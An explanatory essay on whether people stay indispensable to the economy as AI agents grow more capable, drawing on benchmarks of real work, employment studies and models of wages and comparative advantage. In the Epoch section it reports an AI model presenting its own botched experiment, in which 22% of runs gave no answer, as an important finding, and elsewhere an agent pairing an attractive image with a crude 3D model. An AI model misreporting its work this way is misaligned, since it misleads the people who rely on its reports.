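# Can people remain indispensable to the economy as AI becomes more capable?

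## What would it mean for people to be indispensable to the economy?

People are indispensable to the economy if output would fall sharply without their work and nothing else could restore it. This has been true of every economy so far. Land, buildings and machines produce very little unless somebody works with them, so people earn an income, can bargain over it, and have some say in what firms make and how governments act. Whether this will last is now an open question. Technology companies sell AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, and some say they want machines that can do most paid work.

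### The withdrawal test

One way to judge how indispensable people are to the economy is to ask how far output would fall if everyone stopped work tomorrow, and how long it would take to restore it without them. Today, output would fall most of the way to zero. Automated plants would run until they broke down or ran out of materials, and there is no stock of robots ready to do the repairs and deliveries.

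How indispensable people are depends on how far output would fall if they stopped working and how long it would take to recover. If output fell by nine tenths but owners could install replacements within a month, people could only threaten them with the loss of about a month's production. People would be in a much stronger position if output fell by only a third but never recovered. There is no agreed threshold for either quantity, so indispensability is a matter of degree.

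*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) measures how much AI depends on people using θ (theta), the fraction of an AI population's productivity that would remain without the labour, institutions and infrastructure that humans supply. At θ = 0 the AI depends on people completely, and at θ = 1 it does not depend on them at all. θ covers more than people's work, and its value is the same whether replacing people takes a week or a decade.

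Whether people are indispensable also depends on who withdraws their labor. If one baker quits, another takes over and the town still has bread, but if all the bakers quit, it has none. If AI ran the economy with the help of a few thousand engineers, humanity as a whole would still be indispensable, because everything would stop without those engineers. But nearly everyone else could stay at home and output would hardly change. For most people's prospects, the test that matters is what happens when large, ordinary groups of workers withdraw.

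### Jobs, wages, necessity and influence

Public argument about AI is mostly about jobs, but having a job is weak evidence that production depends on the person who holds it. The White House Council of Economic Advisers had a staff of about 35 when Jason Furman ran it. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. If a president kept all 35 anyway, about 25 of them would still have jobs, but little of the council's output would depend on them.

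Medieval farm labourers were necessary but poor. Korinek says in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* that land was the scarce input in that economy. Working the land took human labour, but the population grew until one more labourer produced roughly what he ate, and the lords who controlled the land held the power.

In theory, people could also be well paid without being needed. The economist Pascual Restrepo has modelled an economy in which AI can do all bottleneck work, meaning the work that must expand, or become ever more valuable, for growth to continue. According to the summary in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), total wages in that model end up at least as high as before, but human effort no longer raises living standards. People would therefore fail the withdrawal test or, as Restrepo puts it, "we won't be missed".

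People can have influence over the economy without having a job, earning a wage or being needed for production. For example, a retired shareholder can still vote on who sits on a company's board.

Job counts can also mislead. Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026) reports a remark by the economist Alex Tabarrok that 40% unemployment and a three-day working week are the same thing. Cutting the week from five days to three removes 40% of working hours, and which outcome occurs depends on how society shares out the work and the income. Korinek's lecture adds that the number of people who want work hardly changes, so a drop in employers' demand for labour mostly lowers wages in the long run, and the number of jobs returns to about where it was. Steady employment figures are therefore weak evidence that people remain necessary.

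### What sets the wage

The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker, or one more hour, with everything else held fixed. If ten packers in a warehouse ship 1,000 parcels a day and an eleventh would raise the total to 1,080, the eleventh packer's marginal product is 80 parcels. If each parcel earns the firm two dollars after other costs, that packer's work adds 160 dollars a day. At a wage of 120 dollars, every warehouse in town gains by hiring, and they bid wages up until the gap closes. At 200 dollars, they cut staff. Competition therefore pushes the wage towards the value of the marginal product, though an employer with no rivals can pay less.

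Two inputs are complements when more of one raises the marginal product of the other, and substitutes when more of one lowers it. A scanner that lets each packer handle more parcels is a complement to packers. A robot that ships the same 80 parcels for 50 dollars a day is a substitute, and no warehouse that can buy the robot will go on paying a packer much more than 50. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) writes the extreme case as

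Y = A · F(K, L + M)

where Y is output, A the level of technology, K capital, L human labour and M the labour of machines. Because L and M simply add together, an hour of one is as good as an hour of the other, and production can continue with L at zero.

A worker's wage reflects what one additional worker adds, while the withdrawal test measures what would be lost if all workers left at once. Medieval labourers could therefore be both necessary and poor, because a lord would barely notice losing one of them but would starve if the whole village stopped working.

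Economists often track workers' position through the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work. For most of the past century it was about 60% in the United States, steady enough that students learned it as a "stylized" fact, according to Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). The classic explanation uses the formula Y = A · K^0.4 · L^0.6, where Y is output, A is productivity, K is capital and L is the number of workers. The marginal product of labour is then 0.6 × Y/L. If each worker is paid that amount, total wages are 0.6 × Y, or 60% of output, however much capital the economy accumulates.

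Labour's share has since fallen. It averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020 (S&P Global, 2026). Labour's share of gross domestic income, a different measure, fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in late 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported in Slashdot's *The Big Money in Today's Economy Is Going To Capital, Not Labor*. AI could push labour's share much lower. In the most extreme of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), it falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that in every canonical model of automation, the share approaches zero if automation goes far enough.

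Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) attributes 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in labour's share, because automation raised total income by more than enough to offset workers' smaller share of it.

Labour's share also doesn't measure indispensability, because it only describes the effect of a small reduction in work. In a competitive market, it is the percentage by which output falls when hours of work fall by one percent. With the formula above, halving all hours would cut output by 34%. If the exponent on labour were 0.05 instead of 0.6, halving hours would cut output by about 3%, yet output would still fall to zero if everybody stopped working. If labour had perfect substitutes, output need not fall to zero, however large labour's share had been.

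Indispensability is connected to power through outside options, meaning what each party gets if no agreement is reached. A nurse can refuse a poor job offer if she has another one, and the hospital can turn her down if it has many other applicants. Employers' collective outside option is what they could still produce if workers stayed at home, which is the quantity used in the withdrawal test.

### The Turing Trap

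*The Turing Trap*, by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), makes the best-known argument that being indispensable gives people power. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson objects that engineers have made imitation their goal. He argues that AI complements people when it lets them do new things, and that those who work with it "remain indispensable for value creation" and keep their bargaining power in the labour market and in politics. People lose that power when AI substitutes for them by copying what they already do.

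In his telling, technology has mostly complemented workers throughout history. An employer will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, and median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820. Being necessary gives workers influence because of what they know. Nobody can buy a worker's knowledge outright, and no one person knows enough to run even a medium-sized business, so economic power has had to be spread out. Whoever controls an asset that a firm cannot do without gets a higher income and also "a voice in decision-making". Once that knowledge is in software, a few owners can collect it.

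Everyone could still receive an income in a fully automated economy. Brynjolfsson worries that the recipients could do little to stop a later change that left them with nothing. He compares this with free trade, where economists proposed compensating the losers out of the gains, but the winners reneged as they gained power. What he calls the "Turing Trap" is the situation in which people without power have no way to regain it.

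Critics have challenged the distinction between automating and augmenting. *Turing Transformation* (2023) argues that automating one task can open a job to many more people. Navigation software, for example, replaced taxi drivers' hard-won knowledge of the streets, and many more people could then drive for a living. This is a fair reply about employment but a weaker one about bargaining power, because each driver became easier to replace. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction vague and "empirically undertested", and asks what bargaining power subcontracted workers have at Amazon, which is Brynjolfsson's own example of augmentation. Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that complements and substitutes are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory.

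People can complement AI without being indispensable. An adviser who adds 5% to whatever an AI-run investment fund earns is worth more as the fund grows, so the two are complements and the adviser may become rich. But if the adviser leaves, the fund loses less than 5% of its earnings. Brynjolfsson's conclusion about power depends on people supplying something the machines would do badly without. His essay gives reasons to want this and policies to encourage it, but no guarantee that it will stay true as AI improves.

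### Where economists divide

On 28 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal ran a debate between David Autor of MIT, Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia (MIT Stone Center, *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, 2026). Autor argued that "Technology automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work" (MIT News, *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*). He does not expect a world in which human judgment and empathy have no economic value.

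Korinek, who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic, thinks that world is a real possibility. He and Autor had already argued the point in a New York Times conversation that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises. Korinek said that AI laboratories are making hundred-billion-dollar bets on systems that could replace human labour across much of the economy. Autor replied that Silicon Valley has never employed many people, but its rise coincided with strong employment growth elsewhere. Korinek thinks this record reflects a period when labour was the economy's scarcest input, and "if labor itself becomes optional, that would be very different."

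Gimbel focuses on the next few years. In Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, she says the pressing question about the shock is "how painful is it going to be?" She has reason for calm so far, because her group's October analysis found no clear link between AI use and employment, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. But this evidence is about jobs in 2026, and it can't settle the disagreement between Korinek and Autor.

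Economists are divided on how AI will affect the number of jobs. Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* describes a panel of sixteen economists on which five expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a gain. Different guesses about the speed of AI progress explain little of this sort of disagreement. A survey covered in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* found that experts differ mainly over what a given level of AI capability would do to the economy.

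The dispute is therefore about whether anything would keep people necessary once AI could do their tasks, and there are five main candidates. Comparative advantage is the principle that a party worse at everything can still gain by doing what it is least bad at, which might leave work for people as long as AI's computing capacity is scarce. Coordination costs arise because dividing a job among several people or machines loses time and information, so it may be better to leave the whole job with one person. Accountability may require a human being who can answer, pay or go to prison when something goes wrong. Verification means checking that work was done correctly and as intended, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* relies mainly on it to argue, against Restrepo, that humans "will indeed be missed". Finally, some buyers may trust or prefer a person, and pay extra for one.

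## How much of today's work can AI do without people?

By late 2026, AI agents could do a large minority of some kinds of professional work without human help. The best agent matched or beat a paid professional on 41% of a set of freelance projects, and OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the shorter research tasks that staff gave them. But in a test at the research group Epoch AI, no model met the standard for human staff on any task. Studies of whole economies had also found that AI had little effect on employment.

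Tests on real work are a better guide than ordinary benchmarks to how much work AI can do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that benchmark designers often pick tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on benchmarks. A model can therefore score well and still have only a modest effect on the economy.

### Freelance projects

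The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete paid freelance projects to a professional standard. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) on behalf of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to The Decoder, the projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average.

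Each project consists of a client's brief, the client's files and the work a professional delivered. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. The AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges rate the agent's work at least as good.

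The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. The next best models in the comparison scored about 21% (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

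In the July round, each agent had a desktop computer with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

The agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken the professionals longer. They could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

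The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, but it accepted 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.25%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, untextured 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice how poor the model was.

A rising success rate may have little effect on freelancers until trying an agent first saves clients money, and then have a large one. Suppose a client with a $600 project pays $150 for an agent to try it and $60 to check the result, then hires a freelancer for $600 if the work isn't good enough. With a success rate of 15.8%, this costs $715 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer straight away. With a success rate of 41.3%, it costs $562. The two options cost the same at 35%. The checking cost is invented and real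 projects vary widely in price, but any client who has to pay for failed attempts will face a similar threshold.

The 41.3% score is for freelance projects, which start with a written brief and end with a file, making them unusually easy to hand to a stranger. It is not the share of all work, or even of all remote work, that AI can do. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that "using a computer" is only one task among many in most jobs.

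The results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built a benchmark from fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on it. Neither benchmark is a representative sample of the economy.

### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has tested whether models can do its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new hire, with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each had one attempt and no human help.

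Epoch graded the results against the same criteria it uses for employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met the easier criteria, so 65% of the criteria may be much less than 65% of the difficulty.

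One of the mistakes shows why such work can be risky to use. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the length limit for their responses too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, and a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. But two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their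 own work to better work by people.

The scores come from a handful of tasks at one unusual organisation, and the pass mark is high. They also leave out work that AI already does well. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, AI could keep failing the test while taking over more of the work.

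### Research at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks that its researchers give to coding agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents succeed without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Unlike in the Remote Labor Index, agents did worse on longer tasks. The success rate also depended heavily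 on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Researchers choose what to delegate, so these success rates cover only the tasks they thought worth handing over. OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed between March and October. The rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same if researchers learned which tasks agents are good at, but it would understate the agents' improvement if researchers started handing over harder tasks.

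OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing capacity or 40% of its headcount, EconoTimes reports. The question was hypothetical, and people may choose differently if they actually had to lose colleagues. Still, the answers suggest that losing the agents would now hurt output badly.

That doesn't mean the agents could work without the researchers. OpenAI said in its September report that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. In November, it still described humans as "central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

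### Success rates and the withdrawal test

In all of these tests, an agent gets one piece of work while people keep doing everything else. People measured the bathroom, wrote the brief and kept the power on. The withdrawal test is about what would happen if those people stopped too.

AI's average success rate on tasks can overstate or understate how much work it could do without people, because it doesn't measure how much of the output depends on the tasks that AI can't do. If machines could do every task at an airport except refuelling the planes, they would pass nearly all of their tests, but no flights would leave without people. At an advertising agency, AI might be able to do only half of the tasks, yet the agency might lose few clients without its staff if the other half were mostly internal meetings.

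Success rates are more useful for judging how long people might keep a given kind of work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. So a freelancer whose bargaining power depends on agents being unable to do the work has reason to worry about next year's agents, even if this year's usually fail.

### Jason Furman's council

Furman estimates that ten people with AI could do most of the work of his 35-person White House Council of Economic Advisers. He began with a more provocative remark, telling the news site Axios that if he had to choose between today's AI systems and 20 staff who all had economics doctorates or were working towards one, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI.

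He says the reaction was generally negative, including from many friends and former colleagues. He regrets the example because it shut down a conversation he had wanted to start, but he stands by the claim and now thinks the figure of 20 people may have been an understatement.

He bases it partly on his time as a junior member of the council's staff under President Clinton, when he tracked data, wrote short memos and helped with speeches. He believes AI could easily do 95% of that job under the direction of senior people. The other 5% was accompanying his boss, Joseph Stiglitz, on trips, where he once had to find Stiglitz a new tie after a spill.

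Some critics replied that AI could more easily replace the council's chair than its staff. Furman disagrees, because the chair spends most of the day briefing the president, testifying to Congress and talking to other economists, and AI can't do those things. He also thinks that most junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, are safer than even some senior economists at his old council, because the junior staff run meetings and build coalitions while the senior economists mostly write and analyse at a computer.

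Furman's estimate is an informed guess, since nobody has run the council this way. It is consistent with Epoch's results, where AI fell short on research tasks, because Epoch gave its models no human help, while Furman assumes ten people would stay to direct the AI and discuss its results with others. Whether ten would be enough depends largely on how long they would need to find mistakes like the one in GPT-6 Astra's experiment.

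If he is right, the council would still need people to function, but far fewer of them. It would also have fewer junior posts in which to train future senior economists. But he is describing only the work the council used to do. He treats it as a separate question whether a government should use AI to do the same work with fewer people or to do more with its current staff.

### What has happened to employment

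Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Nothing on that scale had happened by late 2026, but there were signs of harm to young workers.

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare employment across age groups and occupations from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations where AI could do the largest share of the work fell by 13% relative to those where it could do the smallest. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

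The study mainly compares exposed workers with others at the same firm in the same month. This addresses the possibility that exposed workers happened to be at shrinking firms, because a general hiring freeze would affect both groups. The decline was also larger in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks than in those where they use it to help them do the tasks. In November 2026, Furman cited the study's August 2026 update when he wrote of difficult problems in "certain pockets of the labor market".

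The strongest objection is that the decline began when few companies were using AI for much and technology firms had other reasons to hire less. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and these firms were cutting back after a hiring boom during the pandemic. Both could have hit junior programmers harder than, say, junior receptionists at the same firm, so comparing workers within firms wouldn't remove that difference. The Stanford economists found that the pattern remained when they left out technology firms, which weakens this objection. But they infer AI's role from which jobs declined, and they don't observe employers replacing workers with AI.

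Studies of broader groups have found much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Up to 2024, chatbots had made almost no difference to either. Much more recently, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link in the United States.

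These results are compatible with the Stanford study, because the workers it describes are a small group. If young people in highly exposed jobs were 2% of the workforce and 13% of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by about a quarter of one percent, even if none found other work. A change that small is hard to distinguish from normal changes in hiring.

### Why steady employment is weak evidence

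Employment could be holding up for at least three reasons. AI may not yet be good enough to replace most workers. It may be good enough in places where firms haven't yet adopted it. Or people may still be needed even where AI can do their tasks, for example because somebody has to be accountable. Only the third reason could keep protecting jobs as AI improves, but we can't tell from total employment which of the three applies.

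The first explanation can account for much of what has happened so far. The best agent still fails on most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so many employers who would like to replace people can't yet. Jobs where AI already does an important task well are better evidence of whether a protection works.

In radiology, the usual example, some AI products have taken over parts of the work. But radiologists are in short supply, and patients at some hospitals wait more than a month, Chicago Booth Review reports. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products.

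Radiology is evidence that a job can outlast the automation of some of its tasks, partly because radiologists do more than read scans. But an ageing population has also increased demand for scans, and AI still can't do the whole job, so radiologists' experience gives little indication of what would happen if it could.

The same problem affects the long record of failed predictions about technology and jobs. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they still couldn't, so the fact that people had jobs then is no evidence of what would happen to jobs if machines could.

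## If AI can do every task, does comparative advantage protect human wages?

Even if AI were better than people at everything, comparative advantage would probably leave them with some paid work, as long as compute (the computing capacity AI runs on) stayed scarce. But it doesn't guarantee any minimum level of pay. In the leading economic model of such a world, people are also no longer needed, because output would barely fall if they all stopped working.

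### Noah Smith's argument

The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), accepts that AI may eventually beat people at every task. He argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs because compute is limited. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals. Smith expects AI's owners to treat compute the same way, using it where it earns most and leaving other tasks to people.

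In Smith's example, a unit of compute produces $2,000 of value in an hour as an electrical engineer or $1,000 as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. Suppose the human would produce only $20 as an engineer. If the AI sees the patient and the human does the engineering, they produce $1,020. If they swap, they produce $2,200, so the human gets the medical job even though the AI is five times better at it.

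Competition from AI still limits the doctor's pay. If there are too few human doctors, the price of medical care rises. Once that price has doubled, an hour of AI doctoring is worth $2,000, as much as an hour of AI engineering, so owners start moving compute into medicine and the price stops rising. The human doctor does a fifth as much work per hour as a unit of compute, so she can earn at most a fifth of what it earns, or $400 an hour.

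Smith expects that limit to keep rising. He reasons that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's most valuable uses and therefore the cost of using it for anything else. If income per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But they would pay it only if AI couldn't offer an equally good appointment for less, so his conclusion depends on how the price of compute changes as the supply grows.

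Smith makes an exception for energy and land. Human doctors don't run on compute, so a shortage of it holds back AI without holding back people. Energy is different because people and AI both need it. If AI owners can always turn more energy into more compute, they may bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel or food. He compares this with the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

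He thinks most governments would step in before people starved. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said only that plentiful jobs were possible, and he described the essay as an argument for some legal limit on data centres.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages if compute keeps growing. He assumes that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with compute. For each kind of work, the amount done is

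X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to that work, and α (alpha) is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. If α is 5, five units of compute do as much as one worker. Before AGI, α is infinite for some kinds of work, meaning that no amount of compute can do them. With AGI it is finite for all of them, though it may be so large that using AI would be a waste. Restrepo counts physical work too, by treating Q as a bundle of computing and energy that also runs machines, and he assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch.

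He then separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, logistics and science, from accessory work, which can stay fixed while the economy keeps growing. Crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are accessory. ("Accessory" is the term in Restrepo's July 2025 draft, and the October version calls it "supplementary".)

Restrepo concludes that as compute grows, AI ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, so comparative advantage does not reserve any kind for people alone. Suppose AI builds power stations and only people maintain them. As the number of power stations rises and the number of maintenance workers stays the same, maintenance becomes more and more valuable. Because α is finite, it eventually becomes worthwhile to use some compute for maintenance too.

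This is consistent with the original theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. Restrepo points out that the theory never required both countries to specialise. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price at which the goods trade. Only the small country specialises, and people are in that position here.

Once compute is used in all bottleneck work, a worker's contribution is the compute that she frees for use elsewhere. If replacing her would take 5 units, employing her is as good as having 5 more units. Human labour and compute can therefore be added together in a single pool. If returns to scale are constant, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, then output is proportional to the size of the pool. When all work is bottleneck work, this gives

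Y = A · (Q + S)

where Y is output, A is what one unit of compute produces, Q is now the economy's total compute and S is the compute that all workers together save. In today's economy, labour and capital multiply each other, as in the formula Y = A · K^0.4 · L^0.6, so output is zero without labour. In Restrepo's formula they add, and without labour output is still A · Q.

A worker who saves 5 units of compute adds 5 × A to output, so in a competitive market she earns 5 × A. People who do accessory work earn less than the value of the compute it would take to replace them, because at any higher wage it would be profitable to automate their work too.

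Suppose ten workers each do work that would otherwise take 5 units of compute, and each unit produces $10,000 a year, so each worker earns $50,000. If the economy has 100 units of compute, its output is 150 × $10,000, or $1.5 million, and the workers receive a third of it. If compute grows to 10,000 units, output rises to $100.5 million. Each worker still earns $50,000, but their combined share of income falls to about 0.5%.

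Restrepo thinks the real disparity could become far larger. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, that the world's computers can perform about 10^21, and that computing could reach 10^54 in the long run. At that point, labour's share would be practically zero even if replacing each worker took 10^18 operations per second.

The model also contradicts Smith's claim that the cost of diverting AI from its best use rises without limit. With constant returns, each extra unit of compute adds as much output as the one before, so the price of compute settles at A. Wages for the same human work therefore level off too, even as society gets richer.

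Better algorithms needn't lower wages, even though they reduce the compute needed to replace a worker. If AI becomes ten times more efficient at everything, replacing a worker takes a tenth as much compute, but each unit of compute produces ten times as much, so her wage stays the same. Her wage falls only if AI improves faster at her work than at other work.

### Do workers gain overall?

Restrepo's proof that total wages end up at least as high as before AI rests on a thought experiment in which a small, representative group of workers sets up a zone where they produce everything the old way. They would produce as much there as they did before AI. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already put everyone to their most productive use.

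The proof does not apply to individual workers, since a few who are very expensive to replace could account for most of the total. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. A real zone would need land, and its members would have to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if other resources are scarce, but he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

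Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also note in their *Discussion* of the model that it compares full automation with none, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. People now earn more than they would without any machines, so wages could fall far below today's level without contradicting the proof.

How wages reach their final level depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, AI takes over each task only when there is enough compute to make it worthwhile, and wages adjust gradually. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, firms can adopt AI as soon as a method exists. People who do the last unautomated work can then earn a large premium and lose it suddenly when that work is automated.

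Some workers could do well while others lose. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, AI leaves wages in cognitive occupations 11.5% lower than they would otherwise have been and makes other wages grow faster.

### Would the wage cover the cost of living?

A wage equal to the value of 5 units of compute could pay for a comfortable life or for less than a loaf of bread a day. Comparative advantage shows only that two parties can gain by trading, not how much the wage will buy. A person who earns a dollar a day by trading with AI may still be better off than one who earns nothing.

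Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for Epoch AI, argues that wages could fall too low to keep a person alive. He uses the formula

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, including AI workers, K is capital and W is land or any other input that nobody can make more of. The exponents add up to one. If AI workers and capital multiply while land stays fixed, each worker has less land to work with and adds less to output.

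Wages may fall slowly. If land's exponent is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital raises output about 500-fold, which halves the wage. Technology that doubled output from the same inputs would restore the wage. Barnett agrees that innovation could keep wages high for many years, but doesn't think it can do so forever. Even 1% productivity growth a year, sustained for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

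He also describes a way wages could fall sooner. Compute is easier to expand than railways or factories, so AI workers could multiply faster than the equipment they use. Wages would then fall until there was enough equipment.

Before the Industrial Revolution, human biology put a floor under wages. If wages fell below subsistence, people died or had fewer children, and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AI removes this floor, because AI workers can replace the missing people and may need less energy than a person. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

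These forecasts are about wages, not living standards, since people can have other income. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), written by the co-founders of the automation company Mechanize, predicts that wages will collapse while most people become much better off, partly through investment income. Investment income is a separate protection from comparative advantage, and it depends on who owns the investments.

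### The comparison with horses

Horses are the usual counterexample to the claim that comparative advantage protects wages. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived. Smith explains that their food was getting cheaper, but the city land for their stables and the people who looked after them had become more valuable in other uses. A horse could still pull a cart, but what it earned no longer covered the cost of keeping it.

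A critic of Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies the same reasoning to people. If AI can do the same work with fewer physical resources, a person's comparative advantage exists only in theory, because running more AI is a more productive use of the resources that would have kept that person alive.

Smith's main reply is that the cost of chip factories, not energy, makes compute scarce. According to a trend known as Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. Whatever makes these factories expensive doesn't take food from people. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will crowd people out soon, but a weaker one if AI can do every task, because AI could then also build the factories and the machines inside them, leaving land, minerals and energy as the main limits.

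People also differ from horses in that they can own property and vote on how land is used. Those rights might let people survive economically, but they have nothing to do with comparative advantage.

### When full automation lowers wages

The economist Philip Trammell argues that wages don't have to fall at all, even if a robot could do a person's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour would then produce many valuable things, he says, so its price would be high and workers would be no worse off.

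Adding robots that can do everything a person can is like adding people. If the population doubles and so do the tools, buildings and everything else, each worker produces as much as before. Wages fall only if some other input grows more slowly than the number of workers. Trammell concludes that full automation reliably lowers wages when AI is a near-perfect substitute for people and there is also some fixed resource that leaves less for each worker as AI workers multiply. Barnett commented that he had named almost exactly the same conditions. The remaining dispute is over how soon land and other natural resources will become a serious constraint, and Trammell notes that they account for a small share of spending today.

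But Trammell also shows how wages could fall without any shortage of land. Investors can put money either into tools for people or into factories that run without workers. If the automated factories become more profitable, investors will stop paying for tools that earn less, and people will have less equipment to work with. In a simple version of his model where tools and labour matter equally, every doubling in the productivity of automated factories halves the wage. Technology for human workers could prevent this if it improves fast enough.

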